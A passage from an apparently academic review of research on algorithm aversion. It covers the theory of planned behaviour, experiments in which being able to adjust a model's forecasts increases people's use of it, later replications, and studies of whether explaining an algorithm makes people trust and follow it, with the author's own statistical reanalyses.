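Surveys like these don't examine where attitude and PBC come from. Ertel and two colleagues tried to find out by interviewing 12 employees of a German federal agency with about 20,000 staff. The agency was considering a tool that estimates how likely each employee is to resign within six months, based on 30 predictors such as commuting distance, sick days, salary and age. The interviewees were people who might use the tool, including team leaders and personnel planners.

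The interviewees saw a report on the tool's accuracy, and charts of how each predictor raised or lowered the estimated risk of leaving, both across the agency and for a single employee. Most saw little or no use for the predictions when they knew only how accurate the tool was. The charts helped them think of uses. If the tool showed why people were leaving, for instance, they could offer more remote working or childcare. Ertel concludes that transparency improved attitude, because the tool now seemed to suit the interviewees' work, and perceived behavioural control, because they felt able to trace and apply its results.

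Transparency could also backfire. When one chart indicated that civil servants were more likely to leave, an interviewee said there must be a mistake. Others questioned their own intuition when a result surprised them. People can disagree with an explanation, so its effect on their attitude depends on what they already believe.

All the interviewees wanted the tool to inform decisions about staff, but a person to make them. Some worried that managers would lose sight of the individual, which Ertel counts under attitude. One would hand over decisions to the tool only if its predictions were 100% accurate. Ertel counts this under PBC, but it is a belief about the tool, so it would fall under attitude by Ajzen's definition.

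Some of the confidence was based on guesswork. Several interviewees assumed that the tool would learn and make fewer errors the more they used it, without knowing whether it could. Ertel suggests that the term "machine learning" may be enough to create this expectation. If so, people can feel more able to rely on a tool because of a capability it lacks.

The interviews are a good source of hypotheses, but they are a poor test of the theory. The researchers sorted what people told them into attitude, norm and perceived behavioural control (PBC), so the interviews had little chance of showing that these are the wrong categories. There was also no comparison group to separate the effect of the charts from that of talking about the tool for an hour, which may itself lead people to think of more uses for it. The study has no coefficients to separate PBC from attitude, and it has no record of use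 because the agency had not yet introduced the tool.

### From preferring advice to using it

Attitude can correlate strongly with intention but only weakly with behaviour. Across the studies that Armitage and Conner pooled, intention and behaviour correlated at 0.47. In the investment experiment, attitude and intention correlated at 0.69. If attitude affects behaviour only through intention, as the theory assumes, the correlation between attitude and actual trades would be 0.69 × 0.47 = 0.32, and attitude would explain about 10% of the variance in trades. The correlation could be higher or lower with real money at stake.

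Himmelstein and Budescu found in 2023 that people's preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict their use of it. This is more damaging to questionnaires about preferences than to the theory, because preferring one source to another is a general attitude, and the theory is about a specific act, such as using this forecast for Saturday's order. The planner may much prefer to ask the shop staff, but if the model's forecast of 80 is already on her screen and the staff haven't rung back, she may well move her own forecast of 60 towards it.

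The gap may also help explain why some researchers find aversion to algorithmic advice and others find appreciation. Logg and Schlund (2024) examine whether the difference between hypothetical and real judgments accounts for these conflicting findings. Someone who imagines receiving advice can consider only its source, while someone who has to produce an estimate can also compare the advised number with their own.

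One way to get closer to behaviour is to study tools whose introduction is already known to have succeeded or failed. Perez, Brehaut and colleagues (2014), in *Theory of planned behaviour can help understand processes*, did this with two decision rules for emergency doctors, one introduced successfully and the other unsuccessfully. As their title indicates, they think the theory can help explain such results. However, explaining a failure afterwards is easier than predicting it, and two rules can differ in many ways besides the doctors' attitudes and PBC.

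### The call to retire the theory

In 2014 the health psychologists Sniehotta, Presseau and Araújo-Soares proposed that their field retire the theory. Their main objection was that parts of it are false, though they also criticised how much variance it leaves unexplained. The theory implies that everything else about a person, such as age or income, affects behaviour only through the theory's own variables. Yet age, socio-economic status, health and surroundings all predict how physically active people are, even when researchers hold those variables constant.

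They also pointed to experiments, which are rare in this literature. In one, Sniehotta randomly assigned students to messages about their university's sports facilities. A message about the benefits improved attitudes but changed neither intention nor attendance. A message about other people's expectations raised intention but did not change attendance. The message about control affected recorded attendance but did not change PBC or intention. The equivalent for the bakery would be a training course that gets planners to use the model without changing their questionnaire answers.

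Ajzen (2015), in *The theory of planned behaviour is alive and well*, rejected the proposal. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, defends the theory as a way to predict and explain behaviour. The theory offers little guidance on how to change beliefs, so when a campaign fails, the campaign itself may be at fault. The article also calls it odd that critics say the theory is impossible to disprove and then cite experiments against it.

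That objection is fair, but blaming the campaign doesn't explain why intention didn't rise when the message about benefits improved attitudes. A defender of the theory can answer that attitude has little weight for this behaviour, which the theory permits because it lets the weights vary between behaviours. Critics complain that this answer is always available. Researchers could address the complaint by estimating the weights first and predicting the size of the change before they run the experiment.

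Conner, who co-wrote the 2001 meta-analysis, took a middle position in *Extending not retiring the theory of planned behaviour* (Conner, 2014). The critics had anticipated this too, arguing that researchers who keep adding variables such as habit and planning have already stopped believing in the original theory.

Habit matters most for advice that people meet many times a day. *Degree of Reasoned Action Predicts Increased Intentional Control and Reduced Habitual Control*, a study of several health behaviours, found that habits predicted behaviour best when intentions were weak and poorly reasoned. The planner's forty daily orders are probably such a case. If the critics are right, her past behaviour is the best guide to what she will do today, and a company that wants to change her behaviour should start with the routine, for example the number that the order form shows first. If Ajzen is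 right, her intentions still matter, as long as the researcher asks about the right behaviour, such as starting from the forecast every morning this month.

Both could be right about different decisions. The theory suits the decision whether to adopt the model at all, which she may think over. It is less suited to the forty small decisions that follow, because a questionnaire gives her one score for intention and one for perceived behavioural control, and these are the same for every shop that morning. If she follows the model for thirty shops and overrides it for ten, the scores might predict the thirty, but they can't explain why she picked those ten, and whether her overrides helped depends on which shops they were.

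## Do people use an algorithm more when they can change its output?

A planner who changes the forecasts for ten of her forty shops still uses the model for the other thirty, but she might stop using it altogether if her company stopped her from making those changes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people react this way. In their earlier experiments, participants had to use the algorithm's forecasts entirely or not at all, but the new experiments let some participants modify them.

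### The first experiment

The 288 participants, who were 22 years old on average, came to a university laboratory. Each of them predicted the percentile scores of 20 real high school seniors on a standardised maths test, using nine variables about each student. A statistical model built on data from thousands of students used the same nine variables. Before participants decided whether to use the model, the researchers called it sophisticated but also told them that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

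Participants earned $10 for an hour of experiments, plus a bonus for accuracy in this one, which took 20 minutes. The bonus was $5 for an average error of up to 5 percentiles. It fell by $1 for each further 5 percentiles and reached zero beyond 25. Someone who relied entirely on the model would earn a $2 bonus if it performed as usual.

Three groups had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own before they saw any of the model's. The groups differed in what they could do if they chose the model:

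- The first group had to accept every forecast as it stood.
- The second could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.
- The third could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with any number they liked.

A fourth group saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it as much or as little as they wanted, so they had no such choice to make.

Only 32% of people who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast and 73% of those who could replace ten. The two groups that could make changes also predicted more accurately and earned more. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to greater use of the model, since people who could not make changes were no worse at forecasting on their own.

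The fourth group also predicted more accurately than the first, and nobody in it missed by more than 28 percentiles on average. Its members' predictions were about 8 percentiles from the model's, compared with about 19 for the first group, who hadn't seen the model's forecasts. Seeing the model's forecasts first probably gave the fourth group a starting point that kept them from guessing wildly.

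Most people changed the algorithm's forecasts less than they were allowed to. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.7 on average, and only 39% of those who could replace ten forecasts replaced all ten.

### How much control is enough?

In the second experiment, the researchers varied how much people could change the model's output. They recruited 816 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave them the same maths test task, with a bonus of up to 50 cents. When people couldn't change the output, 47% chose the model. When they could, the share was 71% with a limit of 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2.

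Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the forecast but don't much care how much. They may still care a little, because with about 200 people in each group, the 3-point gap between the loosest and tightest limits is compatible with a true difference of up to about 12 points. The researchers also didn't test a limit of 1 percentile, which might have put people off, or 20, which might have attracted more.

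The share of people choosing the model rose by 21 points when they could change its output by 2 percentiles, even though this gave them almost no effective control over a model that was typically off by 17.5. The bonus depended on the average error in steps of 5 percentiles, so such small adjustments would seldom have changed what anyone earned.

In terms of the theory of planned behaviour, the effect is unlikely to come from controllability, because participants in all four groups were free to refuse the model. The groups differed in outcome control, which Ertel classifies as part of attitude.

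### Choosing again after seeing the errors

In the first two experiments, people chose whether to use the model before they had tried it or learned how well they did. But a company needs its planners to keep using a model after it has made errors. In the third experiment, 818 participants from Mechanical Turk therefore made two rounds of ten forecasts, with feedback in between.

In the first round, the researchers required half of the participants to use the model's forecasts unchanged, let a quarter adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and let the rest adjust them freely. Everyone then rated the method they had used, learned their average error and chose a method for the second round. They could use the model alone, their own forecasts alone, or the model with adjustments, which were limited to 10 percentiles for some participants and unlimited for others.

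People who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with their method, and limiting their adjustments to 10 percentiles didn't detectably change their satisfaction. They weren't clearly more confident that the method had performed well (p = 0.20 with the limit and 0.09 without). People seem to have enjoyed adjusting the forecasts even though they weren't sure it helped, which fits Ertel's view that taking part makes them feel more important.

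After the feedback, more than 80% of each group chose to use the model in some way, most often with adjustments. Less expectedly, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts then chose to use the model alone, compared with only 12% of those who had been forced to accept them. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that being able to adjust a model improves people's opinion of it relative to themselves.

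The researchers mention another explanation in a footnote. People who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own in the first round, so they didn't find out how hard the task was. People who could adjust the forecasts did, and that alone could have made the model look better to them. Separating the two explanations would require another group that makes its own forecasts, learns how far off they were, and cannot change the model's.

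An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* made the stronger claim that people forgive errors more readily when they can adjust the forecasts. Satisfaction and confidence had fallen significantly after the feedback only among participants who couldn't adjust them. The published version drops this claim. Participants gave their second ratings after the researchers had shown them two alternative methods, so those who had to use the unchanged model may have become dissatisfied because they had seen a method they preferred.

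### Why small adjustments do little harm

Participants often made the model's forecasts worse when they adjusted them. Whether the freedom to adjust pays off therefore depends on how much damage the adjustments do. The second round of the third experiment gives the figures, in percentiles:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error | Average distance from the model's forecast |
|---|---|---|
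| Model alone | 18.20 | 0 |
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.90 | 5.04 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 | 7.67 |
| Own forecasts alone | 24.50 | 14.72 |

People chose their own method, so careful forecasters may have been more common in some rows than in others. But the researchers decided who was offered limited adjustment and who was offered free adjustment. Errors were also smaller among everyone offered limited adjustment than among everyone offered free adjustment, whatever method they chose.

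The people with a limit did no worse than the model, although they moved its forecasts by 5 percentiles on average. A little algebra shows why. Let e be the model's error on a student and d the person's adjustment, so that the final error is e + d. If the adjustments have nothing to do with the model's errors, and the model doesn't tend to guess high or low, then

average of (e + d)² = average of e² + average of d²

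The first assumption is plausible here, because participants knew nothing about the students that the model didn't. If it holds, adjusting a forecast adds the square of the adjustment to the squared error, so moving it by 5 percentiles adds 25 and moving it by 15 adds 225. A shift of 5 makes little difference when the model is already off by 17.5.

This also helps to explain an odd result in the second experiment. People who could adjust the model's forecasts by 10 percentiles chose the model much more often than people who couldn't, but as a group their forecasts were hardly any closer to the model's (p = 0.48). If people who forecast alone end up 14.7 percentiles from the model, as in the table, the average distance is 0.53 × 14.7 = 7.8 in the group that couldn't adjust and 0.71 × 5.0 + 0.29 × 14.7 = 7.8 in the group that could. The averages match because more people used the model when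 they could adjust it, but they followed it less closely than those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged.

The share of people who choose a model can therefore rise by 24 percentage points with almost no change in how closely the forecasts follow it. Accuracy still improved because many small departures from the model replaced a smaller number of large ones. If every departure had the average size, the added squared error would be 0.53 × 14.7² = 115 without adjustment and 0.71 × 5.0² + 0.29 × 14.7² = 80 with it. Limiting adjustments to 2 percentiles also brought the forecasts significantly closer to the model's.

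Replacing ten forecasts is riskier for the same reason. In the first experiment, people who could replace ten forecasts moved the model's forecasts by an average of 5.3 percentiles across all 20 students. That is not much more than the 4.7 for people who could move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles. But the replacements were concentrated on ten students, whose forecasts moved by about 10.6 percentiles each. By the same rough calculation, this adds 56 to the average squared error, compared with 22 for the smaller adjustments.

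An experiment on air travel in the earlier draft suggests that people couldn't pick out the forecasts that were furthest off, which they would need to do for large changes to be worth making. In it, 1,040 people predicted how US states ranked by number of departing passengers, and could choose to use a model that missed by 4.3 ranks on average. Of those who could replace ten forecasts, 77% chose the model, compared with 47% of those who couldn't change any, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The published paper has three experiments instead of the draft's four, and refers to a replication with a different task in its supplement.

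The draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* gives two reasons why people who could replace ten of the model's forecasts were no more accurate on average than people who couldn't change any. Those who still refused the model were poor forecasters, missing by 9.0 ranks, and many who accepted it made large changes. We can estimate how much those changes added to the error. In the group that couldn't change anything, 47% used the model and had its error of 4.3 ranks, while the other 53% missed by 7.7, which averages 6.1. For the group with ten replacements to have the same average when 23% of its members missed by 9.0, the rest must have missed by about 5.2, roughly 0.9 more than the model alone.

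By this estimate, replacing forecasts made the model about one rank worse for the people who used it. Some of them would have forecast alone if they couldn't change the model's forecasts, and they still did better than they would have alone. Others would have accepted the model unchanged, so replacing forecasts only made their results worse. The gain for the first group and the loss for the second roughly cancelled out.

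In the maths task, ten replacements did improve accuracy, so the result depends on the task. In the air travel task, a limit of 5 ranks led to slightly smaller errors than no adjustment, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

All of this assumes that people have no information that the model lacks. If the planner hears on Friday that the street outside a shop will be closed on Saturday, she needs to cut the order from 80 trays to about 60, and a two-tray limit on changes would prevent her. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments can raise accuracy when forecasters have important information of their own. They also note that none of their experiments used professional forecasters, who are more likely to have such information.

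### The same effect with human advice

If adjustment helps because people are averse to algorithms in particular, it should matter less when the forecasts come from a person. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this with 2,014 participants. Half could use the model's forecasts and half could use those of an earlier, non-expert participant. The researchers gave the average error as 17.5 percentiles in both cases. Only some participants could adjust the forecasts, by up to 5 percentiles.

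Being able to adjust the forecasts raised the share of participants who chose the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the earlier participant's from 21% to 41%. The two increases did not differ significantly. People are reluctant to commit to anyone else's forecasts, and being able to adjust them reduces that reluctance whether the forecasts come from a model or a person.

Adjustment does reduce algorithm aversion if the term means refusing a model that predicts better than oneself, so the paper's title holds in that sense. It does not hold if the term means preferring human advice to equally good algorithmic advice, because these participants already preferred the model. They chose it more often than the person by 25 percentage points without adjustment and by 28 with it.

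### Attempts to repeat the result

The evidence so far comes from one team and mostly from one task. In *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) repeated an earlier experiment on outcome control with participants from two online recruitment sites, Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They published a fuller account in 2023, with a title that begins *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Their results confirmed only part of the earlier findings, and both papers discuss how hard it is to reproduce experiments with people recruited online.

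An experiment about control depends on participants noticing what control they have, so a sample that reads less carefully could show a weaker effect even if the effect is real. In their third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues turned away 206 people who failed a test of whether they had read the instructions, and another 208 left before finishing. The original studies may also have overestimated the effect, and a partial replication can't distinguish between these explanations.

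A third team, Morrison, Kelson and colleagues (2023), used the maths test task again in *You're not the boss of me, algorithm*. They gave 159 participants an algorithm's forecast for each student. One group could adjust it as much as they wished, another by 30% and a third by 2%. According to the abstract, people with more control tended to move further from the forecast. This seems to contradict the paper's subtitle, which links increased user control to "greater adherence" to the algorithm, if adherence has its ordinary meaning.

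The limits could produce much of that result, since someone allowed to change a forecast by only 2% can't end up far from it. The experiment is also weak evidence of whether people would choose to use the algorithm, because all the participants received its forecasts. The part of the title about attitudes has better support. People with more positive implicit attitudes towards algorithms, measured by a sorting task rather than direct questions, stayed closer to the forecasts at every level of control.

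Morrison and colleagues also found that people with more control felt less frustrated. In the third 2018 experiment, people with a limit of 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as people with no limit. These findings are compatible if only very tight limits annoy people. In that case, a company that let planners change forecasts by up to 2% might persuade them to try the model but irritate them once they used it daily. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show this.

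*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, a 2025 replication that varied both explanations and people's ability to adjust the output, also suggests that a tangible sense of control may matter more than seeing how a model works.

### Choosing the model or its inputs

A drawback of outcome control is that people can use it to make good forecasts worse. Process control avoids this if every option is good, for example if the planner chooses between two models that her company has already tested.

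Cheng and Chouldechova tested two forms of process control. Some participants could choose the training algorithm, the statistical method that turns past data into a model. Others could change which input factors the model used. Choosing the training algorithm reduced algorithm aversion, but changing the input factors did not. People who had both process and outcome control were no more willing to use the model than people who had only one.

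The last result resembles the finding that people were no more likely to use the algorithm when they could change its output by up to 10 percentiles than when they could change it by up to 2. In both cases, some control increased use, but adding more did not increase it further. This suggests that designers can choose the form of control that reduces accuracy least without losing many users.

It is less clear why choosing the algorithm worked and choosing inputs didn't. People may see choosing an algorithm as picking an adviser, but choosing inputs as a technical chore. Choosing inputs might also draw attention to what the model leaves out. To test these guesses, an experiment would have to measure how much control each group felt it had.

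Research on business forecasting gives some support to letting people choose the model. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites studies in which giving users control over the model and its settings made them more satisfied and led them to adjust the forecasts less. It adds that people don't always choose the best model but are often good at avoiding the worst. For the planner, choosing a model could therefore partly replace correcting its forecasts. It would not help her on the Saturday when the street is closed, because neither model accounts for the roadworks.

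### Settings that do nothing, and a colleague's approval

People can also rely on someone else to control an algorithm. In *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026) compared this with user control in a hiring task. Their 181 participants played a team leader who rated how well three fictional applicants suited a job. After each rating, they saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, and gave a final rating. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance.

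There were four groups, and the measure was the weight of advice:

- People who received the recommendation with no further control had a mean weight of 0.06.
- People who first set the system's priorities, such as work experience or communication skills, had a mean weight of 0.30.
- People who believed that a colleague had used the system to prepare the recommendation had a mean weight of 0.25.
- People who believed that an experienced colleague had checked the system's recommendations had a mean weight of 0.33.

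After correcting for the number of comparisons, Zysk and colleagues found that only the group with checked recommendations differed significantly from the first group (p = 0.011, against a threshold of 0.0125). They conclude that third-party verification is a promising way to increase use. Their results are not evidence that verification works better than letting users set priorities, because those two groups differed by only 0.03, and a direct comparison between the priorities group and the two groups with a colleague found practically no difference (p = 0.90).

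The priorities group's settings had no effect on the recommendations, as the researchers told participants afterwards. If the difference of 0.24 from the first group is real, people gave the advice more weight because they wrongly believed they had some control over it. The difference is suggestive (p = 0.023) but misses the corrected significance threshold.

It's also debatable whether a colleague's check is a form of control. If participants learn that an expert has verified a recommendation, they have good reason to think it more accurate, and may follow it for that reason alone. To isolate the effect of control, the researchers would need to keep participants' expectations of accuracy the same across groups. All four groups, including the one with "low control", could also ignore the recommendation, so they all had the outcome control that Dietvorst and colleagues varied.

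The comparison group's mean weight of 0.06 is far below the 0.45 that Logg and colleagues found for algorithmic advice, so the large differences may partly reflect an unusually low result in that group. Individual scores in the group also varied widely (a standard deviation of 0.64), as expected with only three ratings per person. The test that found an overall difference between the groups (p = 0.041) has degrees of freedom that fit a sample of 187, not 181, so it may have included people whom the researchers say they excluded. With a p-value so close to the usual threshold of 0.05, a few people could change whether the result is significant.

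### What people will give up for control

In the experiments on adjustment, participants did not have to give up anything to have control. Outside the laboratory, control often involves a trade-off, because a person who keeps the final say may get worse results than one who hands over the decision. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, studied this trade-off in three experiments on investing and dating, with 841 participants in total.

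In the first, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income in the stock market and choosing between a human expert and an algorithm. They were told each option's expected return, either 3% or 21%, and whether they would have control, meaning that the expert or algorithm would give advice and they would have the final say. Without control, the decision and the transfer of money happened automatically. Schaap and colleagues assigned each participant to one of the 16 possible combinations of these features.

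The design can separate a dislike of algorithms from a dislike of losing control. The two are hard to tell apart in many real comparisons, because the algorithm decides by itself while the human adviser waits for approval. Here, participants were as likely to have the final say with the algorithm as with the expert, and the higher promised return was as likely to come with either. A preference for the expert across all the combinations would therefore be evidence of aversion to the algorithm itself.

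People did not clearly prefer the expert to the algorithm. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), their average answer was 3.75, not significantly below the midpoint of 4 (p = 0.13). Across the three experiments, Schaap and colleagues found limited evidence that people are averse to algorithms by default. Both control and benefits affected people's choices, and the importance of each depended on whether the decision was about money or romance.

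People also value control when the adviser is human, which agrees with the 2018 result on the earlier participant's forecasts. But the experiments gave people different amounts of control. A limit of 2 percentiles allows only small changes to the model's forecast, whereas the investors had either a full veto or no control. It would be useful to know whether people would also be willing to give up the rest of their control if they kept a token power, such as the right to change 2% of an investment. If so, most of the value that people place on control would come from having any say at all.

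The returns were also unusually easy to compare, because participants had a table showing that the options would earn a profit of either £30 or £210 on £1,000. The planner has no such table and has to judge from experience whether the model's forecasts are better than hers. The participants also had no money at stake, and people may mind an imagined loss of control more or less than one that affects their own money.

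### How large is the effect?

The 2025 meta-analysis *Interaction Context is Key* pools 89 effect sizes from 32 experimental studies of ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect is 0.23 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who received an intervention would be more favourable to the algorithm than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the interventions did nothing.

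The meta-analysis groups the interventions by whether they target the person, the algorithm or the context. Changes to the context, meaning the environment in which people interact with the algorithm, had the largest effect, at 0.55, which corresponds to about 65% in the same comparison.

The first number averages over interventions of every kind, and the second covers a broad category in which control is at most one element, so neither estimates the effect of control alone. We can put the 2018 results on the same scale with a standard conversion from percentages. The rise from 47% to 70% in the second experiment, averaged over the three limits, converts to about 0.53. The rise from 32% to 76% in the first experiment converts to about 1.05, nearly twice the average for the most effective category.

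The smaller figure is the better guess for a new group of people, since the second experiment was much larger and Cheng and Chouldechova only partly confirmed the earlier results. But even that figure measures only a single choice about whether to use a model, not how closely the bakery chain's planners will follow the forecasts afterwards. In the second experiment, the group with the loosest limit on adjustments followed the model's forecasts hardly more closely than the group that couldn't adjust them.

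## Does understanding an algorithm make people trust and follow it?

The planner's company could explain how the model arrives at its forecasts instead of letting her change them. Many researchers suspect that people avoid algorithms because algorithms are black boxes, systems whose workings a user can't see. But other people's reasoning is hidden from us too. If a shop manager rings to ask for 70 trays, the planner can't see how he arrived at that number, yet she may well send them without asking. She probably feels that she understands him, though she may be wrong.

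### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things such as sewing machines and tides. Participants then wrote a detailed explanation and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, apparently because trying to explain something made people notice how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for devices and natural phenomena than for facts, recipes or film plots.

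*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports a similar illusion about doctors. According to a poster on an earlier version of the research (Cadario, 2020), participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way a doctor, or an algorithm, examines skin scans for cancer. The averages were 5.08 for the doctor and 3.99 for the algorithm. After participants had tried to explain the steps, the averages fell to 4.52 and 3.83. The gap shrank from 1.09 points to 0.69, mainly because participants became less sure they understood the doctor.

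In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) found larger drops in rated understanding in three experiments with about 400 people each. Some participants rated their understanding immediately, and others had to explain the decision first.

| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
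| Assessing applicants from video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing a disease from MRI images | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does the same, but that they assume this less readily about an algorithm. The planner would look at the weather and last Saturday's sales, so she assumes that the shop manager did too.

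To test this, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that it is very difficult. Participants who were told it was easy rated their understanding of a judge at 4.64, compared with 3.76 for those told it was difficult. The message made no difference to how well they thought they understood an algorithm (3.96 and 3.99). After everyone tried to explain the decision, all four average ratings fell to between 3.08 and 3.29.

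None of these experiments measured actual understanding. They infer an illusion of understanding from the drop in ratings, which could have another cause. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also lowers people's ratings of their understanding. Someone who struggles to explain how a zip works may also become less confident that they understand judges' decisions, so the drop may reflect a general loss of confidence more than a discovery of how little they understand judges in particular. Either way, people first claim to understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones, and most of that difference disappears once they have to explain both.

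### Does feeling that one understands lead to use?

People can end up with less accurate advice because they prefer advisers they feel they understand. Yeomans, Shah and colleagues' *Making sense of recommendations* compared recommender systems with people at predicting which jokes someone would find funny, a task that ought to favour people, particularly those who know the person well. The researchers recruited 75 pairs, including spouses and close friends, and used 33 jokes, according to *It's No Joke*, a summary of press coverage. The systems predicted better than strangers, friends and family did, but participants were still averse to relying on them. Yeomans and colleagues attribute part of this aversion to people finding human recommendations easier to understand.

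Cadario and colleagues tested whether raising people's perceived understanding of an algorithm makes them keener to use it. They showed some participants a diagram of how a doctor or an algorithm checks a mole for cancer. In one experiment, the diagram of the algorithm raised perceived understanding from 4.20 to 5.71, close to the 5.79 for the doctor. The intention to use the algorithm rose from 4.61 to 5.31, almost the same as for the doctor (5.32).

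In another experiment, the diagrams nearly closed the gap in understanding (5.92 for the algorithm and 6.15 for the doctor), but intention to use the algorithm was still 0.58 points lower, compared with 1.08 points lower without diagrams. Perceived understanding may therefore explain about half of the reluctance in that experiment, and something else, such as doubts about accuracy, must explain the rest.

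The high ratings may be another case of the illusion. One diagram showed only that the algorithm compares a photograph with a library of benign and cancerous moles, then assigns it to a risk category. It didn't show how a computer measures the similarity of two moles, which is the difficult part, yet ratings after such a diagram were near 6 out of 7.

Cadario and colleagues also measured behaviour, using Google advertisements for a skin cancer app. In one version, people read that the algorithm checks "if skin moles are cancerous moles". In the other, they read that it checks how similar their moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and colour. The click rate was 3.29% for the first version and 6.36% for the second.

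The two audiences may have differed, however. We can calculate from the totals of 14,013 showings and 698 clicks that the second version accounted for about 55% of the showings. Such an uneven split would be very unlikely if each showing had been assigned at random with equal odds, so the way Google distributed the advertisements may have affected the result. The clicks also show only that people wanted to look at the app, not whether they would see a doctor when it told them to.

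*Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, 2024) found that people felt they understood an algorithm better if they believed they could look up an explanation, even when they hadn't read it. The paper attributes this to a feeling of empowerment and warns that it can lead to unfounded reliance. If the planner's software had a button labelled "How we made this forecast", she might trust the forecast more without clicking it. Her sense of understanding would then come partly from a sense of control.

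### Explaining the model or letting people adjust it

These experiments changed what people knew about an algorithm but not what they could do with its output. The 2025 experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* varied both. Participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, using the same six variables as a model: temperature, humidity, wind speed, weather, time of day and type of day. The researchers told them that rentals ranged from 0 to 1,000 and averaged 190, and that the model was off by 80 on average.

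The model was a generalised additive model, a kind that is relatively easy to show to people. It calculates a separate contribution for each variable and adds them up:

prediction = constant + f1(temperature) + f2(humidity) + … + f6(type of day)

Each f can be a curve, so rentals may rise with temperature up to a point and then fall. About half of the participants saw a plot of each variable's contribution (the "white-box" condition), and the rest saw no plots (the "black-box" condition).

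Within each condition, the researchers randomly gave participants one of three degrees of control. Some had to choose between their own predictions and the model's unchanged ones. Others had the same choice but could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles. The rest made no such choice, but saw every model prediction and could change it freely. All participants made 20 predictions for a bonus of up to £5. The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific and excluded 20 who failed attention checks.

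Participants who could adjust the predictions were clearly more likely to choose the model (73.9%, 65 of 88) than those who couldn't (51.1%, 47 of 92, p = 0.003). This supports the 2018 result of Dietvorst and colleagues with evidence from another team and another task. The plots made much less difference. Of the participants who saw them, 63.9% chose the model (62 of 97), compared with 60.2% of those who didn't (50 of 83, p = 0.72).

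Average errors, in bicycles, followed a similar pattern:

| Control over the model's predictions | With plots | Without plots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Up to 50 bicycles | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Unlimited | 96.6 | 102.7 |

The degree of control significantly affected error (p < 0.001). People who had seen the plots did somewhat better in every row, but the effect of the plots was not significant (p = 0.09).

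The statistics only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that a tangible sense of control may matter more than transparency. A significant result for adjustment and a non-significant one for the plots don't establish that the two effects differ, and the paper doesn't compare them directly. We can do so roughly from the published counts:

| | Increase in share choosing the model | 95% confidence interval |
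|---|---|---|
| Adjustment by up to 50 | 22.8 points | 9 to 37 |
| Plots | 3.7 points | −11 to 18 |
| Difference between the two | 19.1 points | −1 to 39 |

The last interval just includes zero (p ≈ 0.07). Adjustment probably had the larger effect on people's choice, but the experiment is too small to confirm this. The evidence on error is even weaker. Seeing the plots was associated with an error about 7 bicycles lower, but the confidence interval extends to a reduction of about 18, nearly as large as the 19-bicycle difference between people who could adjust by 50 and people who couldn't adjust at all.

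In their power analysis, the researchers calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants for a 95% chance of detecting an effect on error as small as the one they observed for the plots. By the same formula, their 280 participants gave them a chance of about 40%. The discussion nevertheless describes the effect of transparency on model choice as "none", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

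The two treatments also differed in strength. Participants had to type a sentence summarising how far they could change the predictions, so they could hardly miss that information. The plots appeared once, before participants knew they would have to choose, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone had studied or understood them. A fairer test would show the contributions for each hour next to the prediction. The researchers also didn't measure how much control people felt they had, so the "sense" of control in their conclusion is inferred from people's choices.

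It is unclear whether explanation and adjustment can replace each other. If they can, plots should help most when people can't adjust. The plots were associated with a larger reduction in error when people had no control (15.4 bicycles) than when they had unlimited control (6.1 bicycles). But the confidence interval for the difference of 9.3 runs from about −16 to 35, which includes zero.

The paper reports no significant interaction for error (p = 0.81 in the text, 0.78 in a table). It doesn't report this test for model choice, where a substitute for control would matter most. The errors also don't measure trust in the model, because people in the first two groups who refused the model predicted without it, and the plots may simply have taught them how rentals depend on the weather.

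### Forecasting software that shows its components

In daily work, a planner would see an explanation next to each forecast. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* describes an experiment that comes closer to this. Participants acted as product managers and reviewed 14-day sales forecasts for three food products, based on real Walmart data. They used one of three versions of the software:

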